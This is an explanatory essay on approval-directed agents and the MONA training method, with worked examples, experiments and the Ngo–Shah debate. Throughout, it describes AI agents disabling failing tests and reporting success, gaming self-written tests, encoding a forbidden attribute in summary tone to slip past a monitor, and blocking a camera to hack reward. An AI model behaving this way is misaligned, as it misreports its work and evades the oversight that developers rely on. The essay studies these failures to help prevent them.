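*Stable Pointers to Value II* (Demski, 2018) compares approval-directed agents with two other designs. It starts with ordinary reinforcement learning agents, which predict their reward and act to maximize it. These agents have an incentive to tamper with whatever supplies the reward, which Demski calls the easy problem of *wireheading*. An agent avoids this problem by evaluating plans with its current utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes. A plan to rewrite the function so that everything scores highly will usually score badly under the current one.

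The *hard problem of wireheading* arises when the score depends on what a human likes, because the agent can then manipulate the human. According to Demski, approval-directed agents avoid this problem by maximizing approval of each individual action instead of planning to maximize approval overall.

In March 2026, Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI modelled on the brain, restated the contrast in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (Byrnes, 2026). One agent acts so that a human will later approve, and the other evaluates its plans by the human's current standards.

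Suppose a coding agent has fixed most of a bug, but one test still fails. The agent can report the failure, or it can disable the test and report complete success, knowing that Hugh will not check. With invented ratings:

| Plan | Hugh's rating after he reads the report | The present Hugh's rating of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Report the failing test | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Disable the test and report success | 0.95 | 0.05 |

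An agent that pursues Hugh's later approval disables the test, while one that applies his present standards reports the failure, even if it is certain that the deception would work. The second agent also rejects a plan to brainwash Hugh, because it judges the plan by his present standards, even though the brainwashed Hugh would approve of it.

The ratings in the last column depend on the evaluator understanding what the plan does. A judge that reads only the final report will give ratings close to those in the middle column, however good its standards are. To train on the last column's ratings, the developer has to show the judge the step that disabled the test.

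Byrnes points to human pride as evidence that a mind can work this way. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty, and Alex takes pride in being honest too. Alex wants Hugh's approval but would not want to trick him into giving it, because at the thought of doing so, Alex immediately imagines Hugh being appalled. Byrnes grants that other motives can outweigh this one, and he says he does not know whether the analogy leads to a way of building safe AI.

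### Obstacles to building one

One of two problems that Byrnes takes from Demski is that a real human could not do the evaluating. The AI's plans would be written in terms of its own model of the world, which people cannot read, and it would probably need billions or trillions of evaluations. Byrnes notes that even one person going about an ordinary day considers several plans per second. The agent therefore needs a learned stand-in for the overseer, which may rate plans differently from the real one. An agent that searches hard for highly rated plans is likely to find those on which the two differ.

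The other problem is that the overseer's knowledge limits the agent. An AI trying to invent futuristic nanotechnology might consider plans involving concepts that Hugh, the overseer, has not yet heard of. A faithful copy of Hugh inside the AI wouldn't understand them either. Demski put the problem somewhat differently, asking how approval-directed systems could compete with systems that plan ahead.

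An AI judge that knows more than Hugh can evaluate steps that he could not, but it is harder for him to check whether he would have agreed with its judgments.

Christiano later proposed a way to deal with both, called *iterated distillation and amplification* (IDA). A person works with several copies of an AI assistant, and together they reach better judgments than the person could alone. Developers train a new model to reproduce the group's judgments more efficiently, and copies of that model become the assistants in the next round. Repeating the cycle is meant to produce an overseer that keeps up with the agent and still reflects what the person would want.

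Byrnes has never thought that these algorithms would work very well. He expects the resulting systems to be too weak to matter much to either the danger from superintelligent AI or its solution. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (Byrnes, 2026) gives part of the reason. Byrnes imagines training a model to copy a game-playing program as it improves over a million rounds, then freezing the copy's weights. He argues that the frozen copy cannot reproduce the long learning process, because the original learned by changing its weights. The only practical way to find out what a million more rounds would produce is to run them. Likewise, Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate a person as they are today, but not the years that person might spend building a new field of knowledge.

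His argument is about imitation by a model whose weights no longer change. Reinforcement learning on a judge's scores changes the policy's weights, so the argument does not show that approval of each step is too weak to train a capable agent. It applies more naturally to a frozen judge, which may have to evaluate ideas the policy learned after the judge's training ended.

In May 2026 Byrnes also questioned whether approval would be enough even if the agent followed it. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (Byrnes, 2026), he argues that a useful AI also needs some desires about how the future turns out. Because human judgment and culture can shift, an AI with such desires might gradually move people's standards towards accepting what it wanted, and each step could be acceptable by the standards of its day. Byrnes has brain-like AI in mind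 and declines to comment on language models.

### Conditions for recovering the design

A method that trains an agent on step rewards would have to meet four conditions to count as recovering Christiano's design:

1. The overseer rates each action before knowing its results. This is stricter than the 2014 proposal, since Christiano allowed Hugh the benefit of hindsight, but ratings based on results would turn approval into another measure of the outcome.
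2. A step gets no credit from later ratings. In the formula for the return, this means setting $\gamma$ to 0, as the training method MONA does.
3. The overseer is competent to judge the step. It has to understand the action and see what the agent knew, and did not know, when it acted.
4. Approval guides the agent's choices and is not a target that the agent tries to obtain. Developers can check when the ratings happen and where the credit goes by reading the training code, and they can test the judge's competence. This condition depends on how the trained model reaches its decisions. A high average score is no evidence that the model meets it, because an agent that exploited the judge's mistakes would score at least as well.

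## Myopic optimization with far-sighted approval

MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), which Farquhar and colleagues published in January 2025, is the training method closest to Christiano's design. The optimization is myopic because training credits each step only with its own reward, but that reward includes an overseer's non-myopic approval, a judgment of how useful the step looks for the rest of the task. An agent can therefore learn long plans from the overseer's judgment of each step rather than from how the plans turn out.

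### The objective

Ordinary reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards the action $a$ with the highest expected return, written here with the step's own reward first:

$$r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

Here $s_i$ is the situation at step $i$. MONA drops the expected later rewards and adds an approval score to the step's own reward:

$$r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)$$

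The *immediate reward* $r^I$ is the reward the task gives for the step itself, and $r^A$ is the overseer's foresight approval of the step. When the coding agent in the calendar task opens the file with the leap-year rule, its immediate reward is 0 because the bug is still there. A judge might still give the step an approval of 0.8, since the agent cannot repair the rule without finding it. In practice a single score often covers both, and Farquhar and colleagues did not separate them in their experiments with language models.

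The training software needs only a small change. After an attempt, it cuts the trajectory into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each step's reward if it isn't already included, and runs the usual update. Plain GRPO would need a further change because it gives every token in an attempt the same advantage.

In a blog post about the method, Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can learn to plan ahead. Under ordinary training, foresight comes from optimization, as the policy tries many early actions and repeats the ones that led to high rewards, whether or not anyone understands why they worked. Under MONA, foresight comes only from the reward, so an early action earns approval only if the overseer sees its value. If the first step of a harmful plan looks no better to the overseer than the alternatives, the agent gets no extra reward for taking it, even if the overseer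 doesn't recognize the plan.

### The test-writing example

The agent that writes its own tests shows the difference in numbers. Using the same invented scores as before:

| Tests the agent writes | Judge's score for the tests | Later reward for the code | Full-horizon total | Myopic total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| Trivial | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

Under full-horizon training, the agent learns to write trivial tests because their total reward over both steps (0.5 + 1.0) is higher than that of thorough tests (0.6 + 0.5). Myopic training uses the same judge and scores but counts only the first step's reward for the choice of tests, so the agent learns to write thorough ones (0.6 versus 0.5). It still learns to write code that passes the tests, because the second step is rewarded for passing them.

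Ordinary discounting would not have the same effect. The thorough tests earn the higher return only if $\gamma$ is below 0.2, and developers normally use values close to 1. For example, *ProCredit* (2026), a method that rewards agents for progress during a task, compares 0.95 with 1. At 0.95, a reward ten steps away still counts for 60% of its value.

A developer could instead give the judge's score more weight. In this example, it would need more than five times the weight of the reward for the code. But to work out that figure, the developer would already have to know about the hack and how much reward it brings.

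### What the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues state MONA's advantage as a theorem about *control incentives*. An agent has a control incentive over a variable if it could get a higher reward by controlling that variable directly. They find these incentives by drawing a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The incentive exists exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the agent's action, through the variable, to a reward that counts towards that action.

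Under ordinary reinforcement learning, such chains run through every later state to every later reward, so the agent has an incentive to control all those states and rewards. Under MONA, it has an incentive to control only the state its action directly produces, the immediate reward and the approval of that action. The action still affects later states and rewards, but training gives it no credit for them.

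MONA therefore removes the agent's incentive to set up a hack for a later step, such as by writing tests that will be easy to pass. The agent still has an incentive to hack the current step by influencing the judge's opinion of the tests it is writing. For instance, it could add a confident comment that persuades the judge that a wrong test is right.

Farquhar and colleagues regard this as progress for two reasons. They think a single action is easier to evaluate than a long plan, because a single action gives the agent fewer ways to tamper with the evaluation and is less likely to lead somewhere unfamiliar. They also think a single-step hack usually does less damage, especially if developers keep the steps small. Both reasons are assumptions rather than part of the theorem.

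The proof is short because the diagram already contains most of the conclusion. The diagram has no arrow from later events to the approval of the current step, so the theorem holds only where the overseer rates steps without seeing their results. The theorem also describes only what training rewards, so it doesn't guarantee how the trained network will behave.

### Three experiments with identical step rewards

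Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments designed to make multi-step hacks easy to observe. In the main comparisons, both methods got the same step rewards and differed only in whether a later reward could count towards an earlier step. Only ordinary training learned the hacks, so the step rewards alone were not enough to prevent them.

#### Writing tests and then code

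The first experiment uses the test-writing task, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash as the agent and a frozen version of the same model as the judge. The agent wrote ten tests for each short Python problem. A test got 1 point if its input was valid and its expected output was correct, 0.3 if only one of these held, and 0 otherwise. The reward for the program included a small penalty for length. Each problem also had 10 to 20 good tests, which the agent never saw, to measure how well its programs really worked.

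Gemini was already good at problems like these, so training would have had little to improve. Farquhar and colleagues therefore told the model in its prompt that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. They acknowledge that this probably affected how the model learned.

Over ten runs of each method, agents trained the ordinary way earned higher measured reward, but their programs did badly on the hidden tests. Agents trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs. Both kinds of agent tried writing trivial tests at some point during training, but only ordinary training reinforced this.

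The agents' outputs show how the hack developed. After 300 to 400 training steps, both agents were making fewer mistakes, but the ordinary agent's tests were already narrower. One problem asked for a function that capitalizes the first and last letters of every word in a text, and the ordinary agent tested it only on single words and an empty text. After about 500 steps, it answered a sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, each with a list that was already in order. Its program returned the list unchanged, whereas the MONA agent's program sorted it. Later, the ordinary agent settled on repeating one test and returning a constant.

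Two details of the set-up affect how much this result shows. The judge's score counted for only a tenth as much as the reward for the code, so ordinary training gave the agent very little incentive to score well with the judge. The judge also ignored how much of the problem the tests covered, so ten copies of one correct test could get full marks. The judge in the worked example, by contrast, slightly prefers thorough tests. MONA removed the agent's incentive to write trivial tests without adding one to write thorough tests, so any thoroughness presumably came from the model's existing habits. A model that initially wrote less thorough tests might have continued to do so.

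#### Loan decisions

In the second experiment, the same model assessed invented loan applications. Each mentioned a personal attribute of the applicant that the agent was not supposed to use. The agent first summarized the application, then accepted or rejected it after reading only its own summary. A frozen monitor read the summary and penalized any reference to the attribute. The decision earned +1 if it matched the correct label and −1 if it didn't.

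Farquhar and colleagues deliberately biased the labels so that the applicant's finances predicted 70% of them and the forbidden attribute predicted them all. An agent that relied on the finances alone would average a reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

Ordinary training produced an agent that scored well above 0.4, even though the monitor almost never objected. The agent had learned to convey the attribute through the tone of its summaries, so that similar finances sounded more worrying for one group than for another. To confirm this, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the attribute in each application. The ordinary agent's reward fell sharply. The MONA agent's reward, which was about 0.4, barely changed.

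To check whether the two steps were working together, they also gave the ordinary agent's summaries to an untrained copy of the model. Early in training, the slanted summaries swayed the untrained copy too, so the hack needed little coordination. Later, the trained agent benefited much more from its summaries than the untrained copy did, which showed that the hack had come to depend on both steps.

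The monitor mattered very little. In one run, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed its sign, rewarding the agent for mentioning the attribute. The agent still didn't mention it and conveyed it through tone instead. They think the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training began. With or without the monitor, the decisive factor was whether the reward for the loan decision could shape the summary. This suggests a weakness in designs that combine a judge of the agent's reasoning with an outcome reward, because a summary can satisfy the judge while conveying the information the judge is meant to keep out.

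#### The camera and the boxes

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a toy world that allows longer sequences of actions. An agent on a 4-by-4 grid can push two boxes into a hole. It gets a reward of 1 for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 per move. The episode ends when a camera detects a box entering the hole, so the designers intend the agent to push in only one. The hack is to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes into the hole.

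Farquhar and colleagues based the approval score on how much reward a policy that solved the task as intended could still collect from each position. They added random noise to imitate less competent overseers and varied how many steps ahead the agent was trained to optimize.

With accurate approval, an agent that optimized one step at a time pushed in a single box, while agents with a longer horizon learned to hack the reward by blocking the camera. With noisy approval, the one-step agent often failed at the task. A somewhat longer horizon could restore good performance without hacking, even when the noise was large. But very noisy approval led to more hacking than no approval.

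To test whether MONA works only by keeping the agent from discovering the hack, Farquhar and colleagues started training from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA trained the hack away in about as many steps as it takes to learn the intended behaviour from scratch. This is good evidence that the method also changes what training reinforces.

In another variant, the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes the hack required, the longer the optimization horizon could be before the agent learned the hack. Developers can't easily use this result to choose a horizon, because they usually won't know how complicated the simplest hack is.

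Another environment, described in the paper's appendix, gave no clear result. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents experimented with signalling to each other, sometimes by encoding their limits in their opening bids, but they ended up bidding as high as their limits allowed, as they did under MONA. Ordinary training therefore does not always teach agents a multi-step hack, even when the hack would increase their reward.

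### A learned overseer in place of an exact one

The exact approval in Camera Dropbox comes from a policy that already does what the designers want. People training an agent for a real task don't have such a policy, since if they did, they wouldn't need to train another. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, the independent researcher Nathan Heath replaced the exact approval with a learned one. He trained two simple classifiers on sampled moves, one to predict whether a move would lead to the intended behaviour and the other whether it would lead to the hack. A move's approval was the difference between the two predictions.

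| Training | Moves in training | Episodes with the hack | Episodes with the intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 1,000,000 | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA, exact approval | about 1,000,000 | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA, best learned overseer | 1,536 | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data that DeepMind released with its code. Heath used those data to confirm the published contrast. He also reran a simpler version of the experiment without a neural network, but he didn't repeat the full neural-network training. The two rows are therefore more a check on DeepMind's reporting than an independent replication.

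The last row is new, but it is hard to interpret because the overseer was worse and the agent also got roughly 650 times less training. The agent trained for only 1,536 moves, or about 31 episodes at the maximum length of 50 moves. With so little practice, it would probably fail most of the time even with a perfect overseer. A fair comparison would train the agent for the same number of moves under each overseer.

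The absence of hacking is also weak evidence that the learned overseer is safe. The hack requires blocking the camera and then pushing in both boxes, which takes more skill than pushing in one, and the agent could rarely do even that. Heath makes this point and adds that most of his results come from single runs. With longer training, the agent might learn the task or the hack. His experiment doesn't show whether MONA works with an imperfect learned overseer, which is the only kind a developer is likely to have.

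### Costs and limits

MONA does nothing about single-step hacks. In the test-writing environment, the agent sometimes hard-coded the expected answers to its tests. The penalty for long programs outweighed any reward gained this way, but MONA itself did not discourage it. MONA also wouldn't discourage a chatbot from flattering its users, because each flattering reply gets immediate approval.

The method also gives up good strategies that the overseer cannot foresee. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled experts at the time but turned out to be brilliant. An agent whose foresight came from those experts' approval would have been very unlikely to learn it. In Go this would be a pure loss, since the rules define winning exactly. In a task with an unreliable reward, the overseer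 may be unable to tell whether a baffling move is brilliant or the start of a reward hack.

How much performance MONA gives up depends on the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds an optimal policy if the overseer scores each action by the reward an optimal policy could go on to collect. If the overseer instead uses the reward a given expert could go on to collect, the agent does at least as well as that expert, whereas imitation can at best match the expert. Both results assume that the overseer knows these values exactly, so they show what MONA could achieve in principle, not what it will achieve with an AI judge.

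A reader of the blog post asked whether the agent would ever do better than an overseer that chose the actions itself. The reply was that the agents in both language-model experiments improved on their starting point, even though the same model served as overseer. This is only partial evidence, because some of the feedback came from running the programs and checking the loan decisions rather than from the overseer's opinion, and the coding agent started with instructions to do badly.

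#### Choosing the size of a step

Because MONA only prevents hacks that take more than one step, developers have to decide how much the agent may do in a step. Farquhar and colleagues advise keeping each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, and safely smaller than what the agent would need to do something unacceptably dangerous. A step might be a long piece of work for a weak agent, but even a short one might be too much for an agent far more capable than people. Farquhar and colleagues don't know how short that agent's steps would have to be.

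The paper also describes an intermediate version called *M-step myopia*, in which training counts the immediate rewards of the next $M$ steps in full, adds the overseer's approval at the end of that stretch, and ignores everything later. Discounting, by contrast, only shrinks distant rewards. In general, a larger $M$ makes the agent more capable but gives it more opportunity for multi-step hacks. The test-writing task has only two steps, so looking two steps ahead is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

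The trade-off is not perfectly regular, because looking further ahead can lower the total reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead collects 91 in total and one that looks two steps ahead collects −91. When $M$ exceeds one, the agent's later choices also affect how it learns to make its earlier ones. The researchers say the effects are hard to predict but probably milder than those of full-horizon training.

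#### What can still go wrong

An agent trained with MONA would learn a multi-step hack if each step happened to look best to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues consider it much less dangerous for an agent to stumble on such a hack than for training to search for one.

An agent might also have goals that differ from its reward, reason about them while working, and take an action that commits its later steps to pursuing them. MONA's training gives it no incentive to do so, but might still select such an agent because it is good at the task in other ways. Farquhar and colleagues say this concern comes largely from Richard Ngo's arguments against myopic training. This possibility also means that MONA alone cannot satisfy the last condition for recovering Christiano's design, which is that approval should guide the agent's choices instead of being a target.

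#### When to use it

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still detect most reward hacking and fix the reward, and that better monitoring was an easier remedy. They expected this to change once agents could hide their hacks or prevent anyone from correcting them.

They made an exception for any safety property where a developer can't accept even rare hidden failures and doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. They compared training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, because whatever the treatment misses survives. The loan experiment suggests this exception was already relevant to models of that period, since Gemini 1.5 Flash learned to get information past a monitor that read everything it wrote.

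### Language-model agents since 2025

Farquhar and colleagues presented MONA at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. Rohin Shah, a co-author, later said the core team had moved on to other work and hoped others would test the method on tasks not chosen for being easy to hack. As of December 2026, there appears to be no published test on language-model agents that work over dozens of steps. Both of DeepMind's language-model experiments had only two steps.

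In the discussion of the blog post, Shah sketched how MONA might work for a computer-using agent. If the agent is booking a restaurant table, a careless overseer might approve of clicking on the menu. The overseer can see what the agent has done so far, so at the next step it should approve of going back, and then of opening the booking page. Shah expected such an agent to be somewhat inefficient but not useless. He took no position on how it would compare with one trained on outcomes.

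To prevent silly mistakes, he also suggested letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. This seems harmless when each action is a single click, but he also recommended steps of perhaps 100 clicks, and the screen after 100 clicks may show most of the outcome. The larger the step, the closer this comes to rating the agent by its results.

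Another participant in the discussion proposed a design for long chains of reasoning. Two AI debaters argue about which of two possible next steps is better, and a person decides. The person should mark down any step that makes a leap they can't follow, even if the leap is correct. A judge model learns to imitate these decisions and supplies the approval. This would make the approval scalable, though the agent would probably need more steps to reach the same conclusion.

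When asked why AI companies weren't already training agents this way if it worked, Shah declined to speculate about the companies. He said that MONA often lowers the measured reward, and that there was too little serious reward hacking at the time to make that worthwhile.

Some later research combines step rewards differently without making training myopic. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes evidence that summing the rewards of future steps is a main reason why models learn to hack step-level reward models. Replacing the sum with the lowest future reward substantially reduced the problem. In the test-writing example, if the code passes exactly half of the thorough tests, writing thorough tests earns the lower of 0.6 and 0.5, and writing trivial tests earns the lower of 0.5 and 1.0, so both earn 0.5. This removes the advantage of trivial tests, but it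 also cancels the judge's preference for thorough ones, because the later reward still affects the choice of tests.

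## Approval that depends on outcomes

Myopic training gives a step no credit for later rewards, but an overseer can reintroduce that credit by basing approval on later results. Suppose a judge rates the agent's choice of tests by how many of them its later program passes. This rewards the agent for choosing tests that its program will pass, even though the training software uses only the current step's reward. *Outcome dependence* is the degree to which developers compute a step's approval from the agent's actual results or fit it to them. When approval depends on outcomes, MONA's theorem about control incentives no longer applies.

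Farquhar and colleagues expect that making approval depend more on outcomes will raise the measured reward, including reward from hacks, and make the agent less safe. They say approval should not use direct observations of what an action led to, which rules out several common ways of labeling steps automatically.

### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six constructions, roughly from the safest to the least safe. An invented two-step hack in the calendar task shows how they differ. Suppose the agent may edit any file and gets a reward of 1 if the project's test command reports success. It can change a setting so that the command skips every test labelled "slow", and then label the failing leap-year test "slow". The hack needs both edits. Hugh, the overseer, has to rate the new setting.

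1. *Hugh predicts how he would finish the task himself.* The setting would not help him repair the leap-year rule, so he gives it no approval. This is one of the safest options and the most restrictive, because Hugh must be able to complete the whole plan.
2. *Hugh predicts how useful the step is if the agent carries on, without seeing what it does next.* He might give the setting a little credit for making the tests run faster, which is a reason he understands. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases, since evaluating a plan is easier than carrying it out. They used it in their main experiments.
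3. *Hugh delegates the prediction to a stronger predictor*, such as a prediction market or a research team. A stronger model might forecast a 95% chance of success because it expects the agent to relabel the test. If Hugh receives only the number, he approves the first half of a hack he knows nothing about.
4. *Hugh finishes the task in a simulation and uses the resulting reward.* He continues from a copy of the project and repairs the rule honestly, so the setting earns nothing extra. But if the agent also left a comment saying that date tests belong in the slow group, Hugh might follow it and complete the hack without realizing.
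5. *The agent finishes the task in a simulation.* It relabels the test in the copy, the command reports success, and the setting gets full approval. This discourages only hacks that need something the copy lacks, such as a live server.
6. *The agent finishes the task in the real project, and Hugh calculates the same return as ordinary reinforcement learning.* The result is ordinary training under another name.

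The order is a conjecture that *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* set out to test. The paper's learned overseer predicted outcomes, but it could give low scores to the steps that lead to a hack because its training labels identified hacking. Approval that depends on outcomes becomes dangerous when the outcome measure counts the hack as a success, as the test command does here.

### When a frozen model finishes the task

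Farquhar and colleagues tested outcome-dependent approval on the loan task. The agent again summarized each application, and training remained myopic. In one version, a language model rated the summary. In the other, a frozen model read the summary and made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision served as the approval for the summary.

In the second version, another model, which never learns, takes the remaining step. The agent can't coordinate with its later self, but it can still influence that model. It quickly learned to convey the applicant's nationality, which it was not supposed to use, through the tone of the summary. Changing only the nationality again confirmed that the decisions depended on it.

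The signal can be subtle, as in two summaries that an ordinarily trained agent wrote about an applicant with $355 a year left after expenses. When the application called her Welsh, the agent described her debt-to-income ratio as very low. When the application called her English, the agent wrote that the narrow margin needed careful consideration.

A coding version would give an agent's plan to a fixed copy of the model, run the tests on the code the copy writes, and rate the plan by the results. The agent might then learn to write plans that lead the copy to handle the tested inputs as special cases.

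### Why the hack returns

Suppose the overseer sets the approval equal to the expected later rewards that MONA drops:

$$r^A(s_i, a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right]$$

The agent now maximizes $r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)$, the same sum that ordinary training maximizes. If the only reward comes at the end and $\gamma = 1$, this sum reduces to the expected final reward after the step. An agent that greedily picks the most approved action therefore picks the one with the highest expected final reward, even if that reward comes from a hack.

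In the test-writing example, a judge that accurately forecasts the pass rate gives 0.5 to thorough tests and 1.0 to trivial ones, so the agent writes trivial tests. Adding the judge's opinion of the tests themselves doesn't help, because it only restores the full-horizon totals, which are also higher for trivial tests. The judge makes no mistakes in this example, and a less accurate one might have done less harm.

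The expected reward of a step also depends on how the agent takes the remaining steps. Suppose an honest repair of the calendar program passes half the time. If the agent never relabels tests, the new setting has an expected reward of 0.5, no more than any other step. But if the current agent relabels the failing test one time in ten once the setting is in place, the setting's expected reward rises to 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. Training then makes the setting more common. It also makes relabelling more common, because relabelling has an expected reward of 1.0, compared with 0.5 for an honest repair. When the agent relabels nine times in ten, the setting's expected reward is 0.95. A developer who keeps updating the forecasts to match the current agent can therefore teach it a long hack through a series of myopic updates.

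The theorem that MONA can find an optimal policy relies on the same reasoning, so it is reassuring only if the reward measures what the designers want. In Camera Dropbox, the approval came from a policy trained on a corrected reward that subtracted a point for the second box, so accurate forecasts led to the intended behaviour.

### Ngo's case against myopic training

In 2020, before MONA existed, Richard Ngo used a similar equivalence to argue that myopic training has major drawbacks and no clear safety benefit.

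A myopic agent learns nothing from later rewards, so Ngo argues that the overseer's approval of each step must include an estimate of its distant consequences if the agent is to do anything useful over many steps. The overseer must therefore know in advance how the agent should reach its goal, and may have to be considerably more intelligent than the agent. Ordinary training only requires recognizing a good result. For example, a simple rule can score a finished game of Go, and Ngo thinks that having to understand the merits of each move would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades. Similarly, an overseer in ordinary training can wait for the reply to an email before judging whether the agent should have sent it.

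He then supposes that the overseer can make these estimates accurately. If approval equals the true value of each step, the same long-term planning earns high scores under myopic and ordinary training. Ngo also shows that the conversion works in the other direction. Any approval function $M$ has an equivalent reward for an agent that looks ahead:

$$R(s, a, s') = M(s, a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s', a')$$

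Here $s'$ is the situation after the action. The judge originally scored thorough tests 0.6 and trivial ones 0.5. If the approval of the later code equals its pass rate, which is 0.5 with thorough tests and 1.0 with trivial ones, then with $\gamma = 1$ the converted rewards for writing the tests are 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 and 0.5 − 1.0 = −0.5. Adding the reward for the code gives totals of 0.6 and 0.5, so even a full-horizon agent now writes thorough tests. Ngo concludes that the safety comes from the overseer's judgments rather than from the myopia.

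Ngo's last premise is that an overseer may be manipulated by its own predictions of what an agent will do. For example, an agent might write a novel one paragraph at a time, planning to fill it with propaganda for AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the later ones, and the propaganda in that prediction may influence it. A vaguer prediction would avoid this, but Ngo doubts that it would be good enough for difficult work such as building a rocket, where the overseer has to foresee which nuts and bolts the rocket will need months later.

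So Ngo believed that an overseer good enough to train a capable agent would bring back the dangers of judging by outcomes. The one difference he granted is that ordinary training teaches an agent to seek out moments when it can raise its reward by tampering with the training process, while myopic training mostly does not. But he considered it very unlikely that an agent would discover such tampering by chance. He was more interested in adding some myopic supervision to largely ordinary training.

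### The reply, and when it holds

Rohin Shah, who later co-authored MONA, agreed that myopic training does not necessarily produce an agent that thinks myopically. He also accepted that perfect approval has an equivalent reward, but saw little reason to convert the approval into that reward, because the agent would then have to solve the credit assignment problem again.

His main reply was that a small error in a reward can make a catastrophic strategy the best one, whereas a small error in approval is unlikely to. He gave the example of a boat-racing agent that learned to go round in circles because its automated reward favoured this. A person rating its moves would not have approved of the circling.

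The equivalence applies to the true value of a step, but a forecast includes only what the forecaster foresees. If Hugh doesn't foresee that the agent will relabel the leap-year test, he gives the new setting no credit for the success that follows. If he foresees the relabelling and recognizes it as cheating, he rates the setting lower. The setting gets credit for the hack only if Hugh predicts the success and either doesn't understand where it comes from or doesn't mind. Developers create this situation when they train a judge to predict test results, because the judge can learn that a setting often precedes success without learning why.

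Ngo answered that an overseer could notice and penalize the same things during ordinary training that it notices during myopic training. That is true of hacks the overseer notices, but MONA's later experiments involved hacks the overseer missed, and they are good evidence against the claim that myopia adds nothing. They don't address Ngo's argument about competitiveness, because the two-step language-model tasks required very little foresight. For harder tasks, Shah hoped for an overseer more capable than the agent, built from several AI systems working together or debating each other.

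Shah also suggested letting the whole trajectory play out and then approving each step separately, which would make the overseer's job easier. Ngo pointed out that the overseer would then be doing the credit assignment that myopic training had removed. If a series of actions tricks the overseer into admiring the final result, each action in the series gets more approval. Shah agreed that a developer worried about manipulation over a certain number of actions should evaluate the agent before it takes that many.

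Shah's reply therefore holds when the overseer approves a step for reasons it understands and hasn't seen what follows. The reply weakens as the overseer's forecast gets closer to the true value, either because the overseer has seen the result or because developers trained it on many such results. In the second case, hiding the result from the overseer is not enough, because it has already learned what usually happens next.

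### Where common step labels fall

Developers rarely describe their step labels in terms of outcome dependence, but the way they make the labels usually shows how strong it is.

| Source of the label | What is available when scoring the step | How the agent's results enter the score |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts from that point | Results of several continuations | Directly |
| Judge trained to predict success | The attempt so far | Through the judge's training |
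| Judge shown a reference solution | The attempt so far and a correct solution | Not at all, unless the judge was also trained on results |
| Judge shown the finished trajectory | Everything the agent did, and often the result | Directly, if the judge uses hindsight |

To label a search in the calendar task with *rollouts*, a developer could resume the task eight times from just after the search. If six attempts pass the tests, the search gets a score of 0.75. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, describe AgentPRM, an earlier method that estimates step values this way. In terms of the six constructions, the agent finishes the task in a simulation. If the simulation uses the training environment and its tests, any hack that works in training works there too. Yao and colleagues also consider the method impractical for long tasks because of the extra rollouts.

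A *judge trained to predict success* scores a step without those rollouts. OpenHands Critic, for example, was trained on coding trajectories and their final test results. It resembles an overseer using foresight because it can score an unfinished attempt, but its score estimates how often similar attempts succeeded.

Such forecasts can also transfer poorly to other agents. Yao and colleagues used the critic to pick one of eight attempts by Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. The chosen attempts solved 57.8% to 60.4% of the issues, depending on how much of each attempt the critic read. A random choice would have solved 58.6%.

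*Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) uses predicted outcomes as rewards in GRPO. Its model, Precog-RM, turns each action and each response from the environment into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then checks whether an unfinished attempt is closer to known successes or known failures on the same task. When the prediction is confident enough, the software stops the attempt and uses the predicted result as the final reward. On customer-service tasks for an online shop, this cut training computation by up to 47.3% with about the same success rate. But the predictions come without explanations, and if earlier successes included hacks, an attempt that resembled them would probably earn a high reward.

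A *reference solution*, by contrast, exists before the agent starts, so a hack doesn't improve the score merely by passing the tests. A judge that scores a step by whether it would help reach that solution is close to the first construction, with the solution's author in Hugh's place. But the judge may mark down a good repair that takes another route. Resemblance to the solution can also be a weak predictor of success. Yao and colleagues measured the share of the reference solution's changed files that an agent had opened or edited so far. At its best, after 25 steps, this measure ranked a random successful attempt above a random failed one about 61% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

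A *finished trajectory* gives the judge the most information. SWE-RM, another model that Yao and colleagues tested, reads a complete attempt and predicts whether it solved the issue. A developer could give a judge the same information and have it score each step instead. If the judge then scores steps higher because they led to success, its approval is close to an ordinary return. Telling the judge to consider only the information the agent had at the time should help, though the result may still influence its scores.

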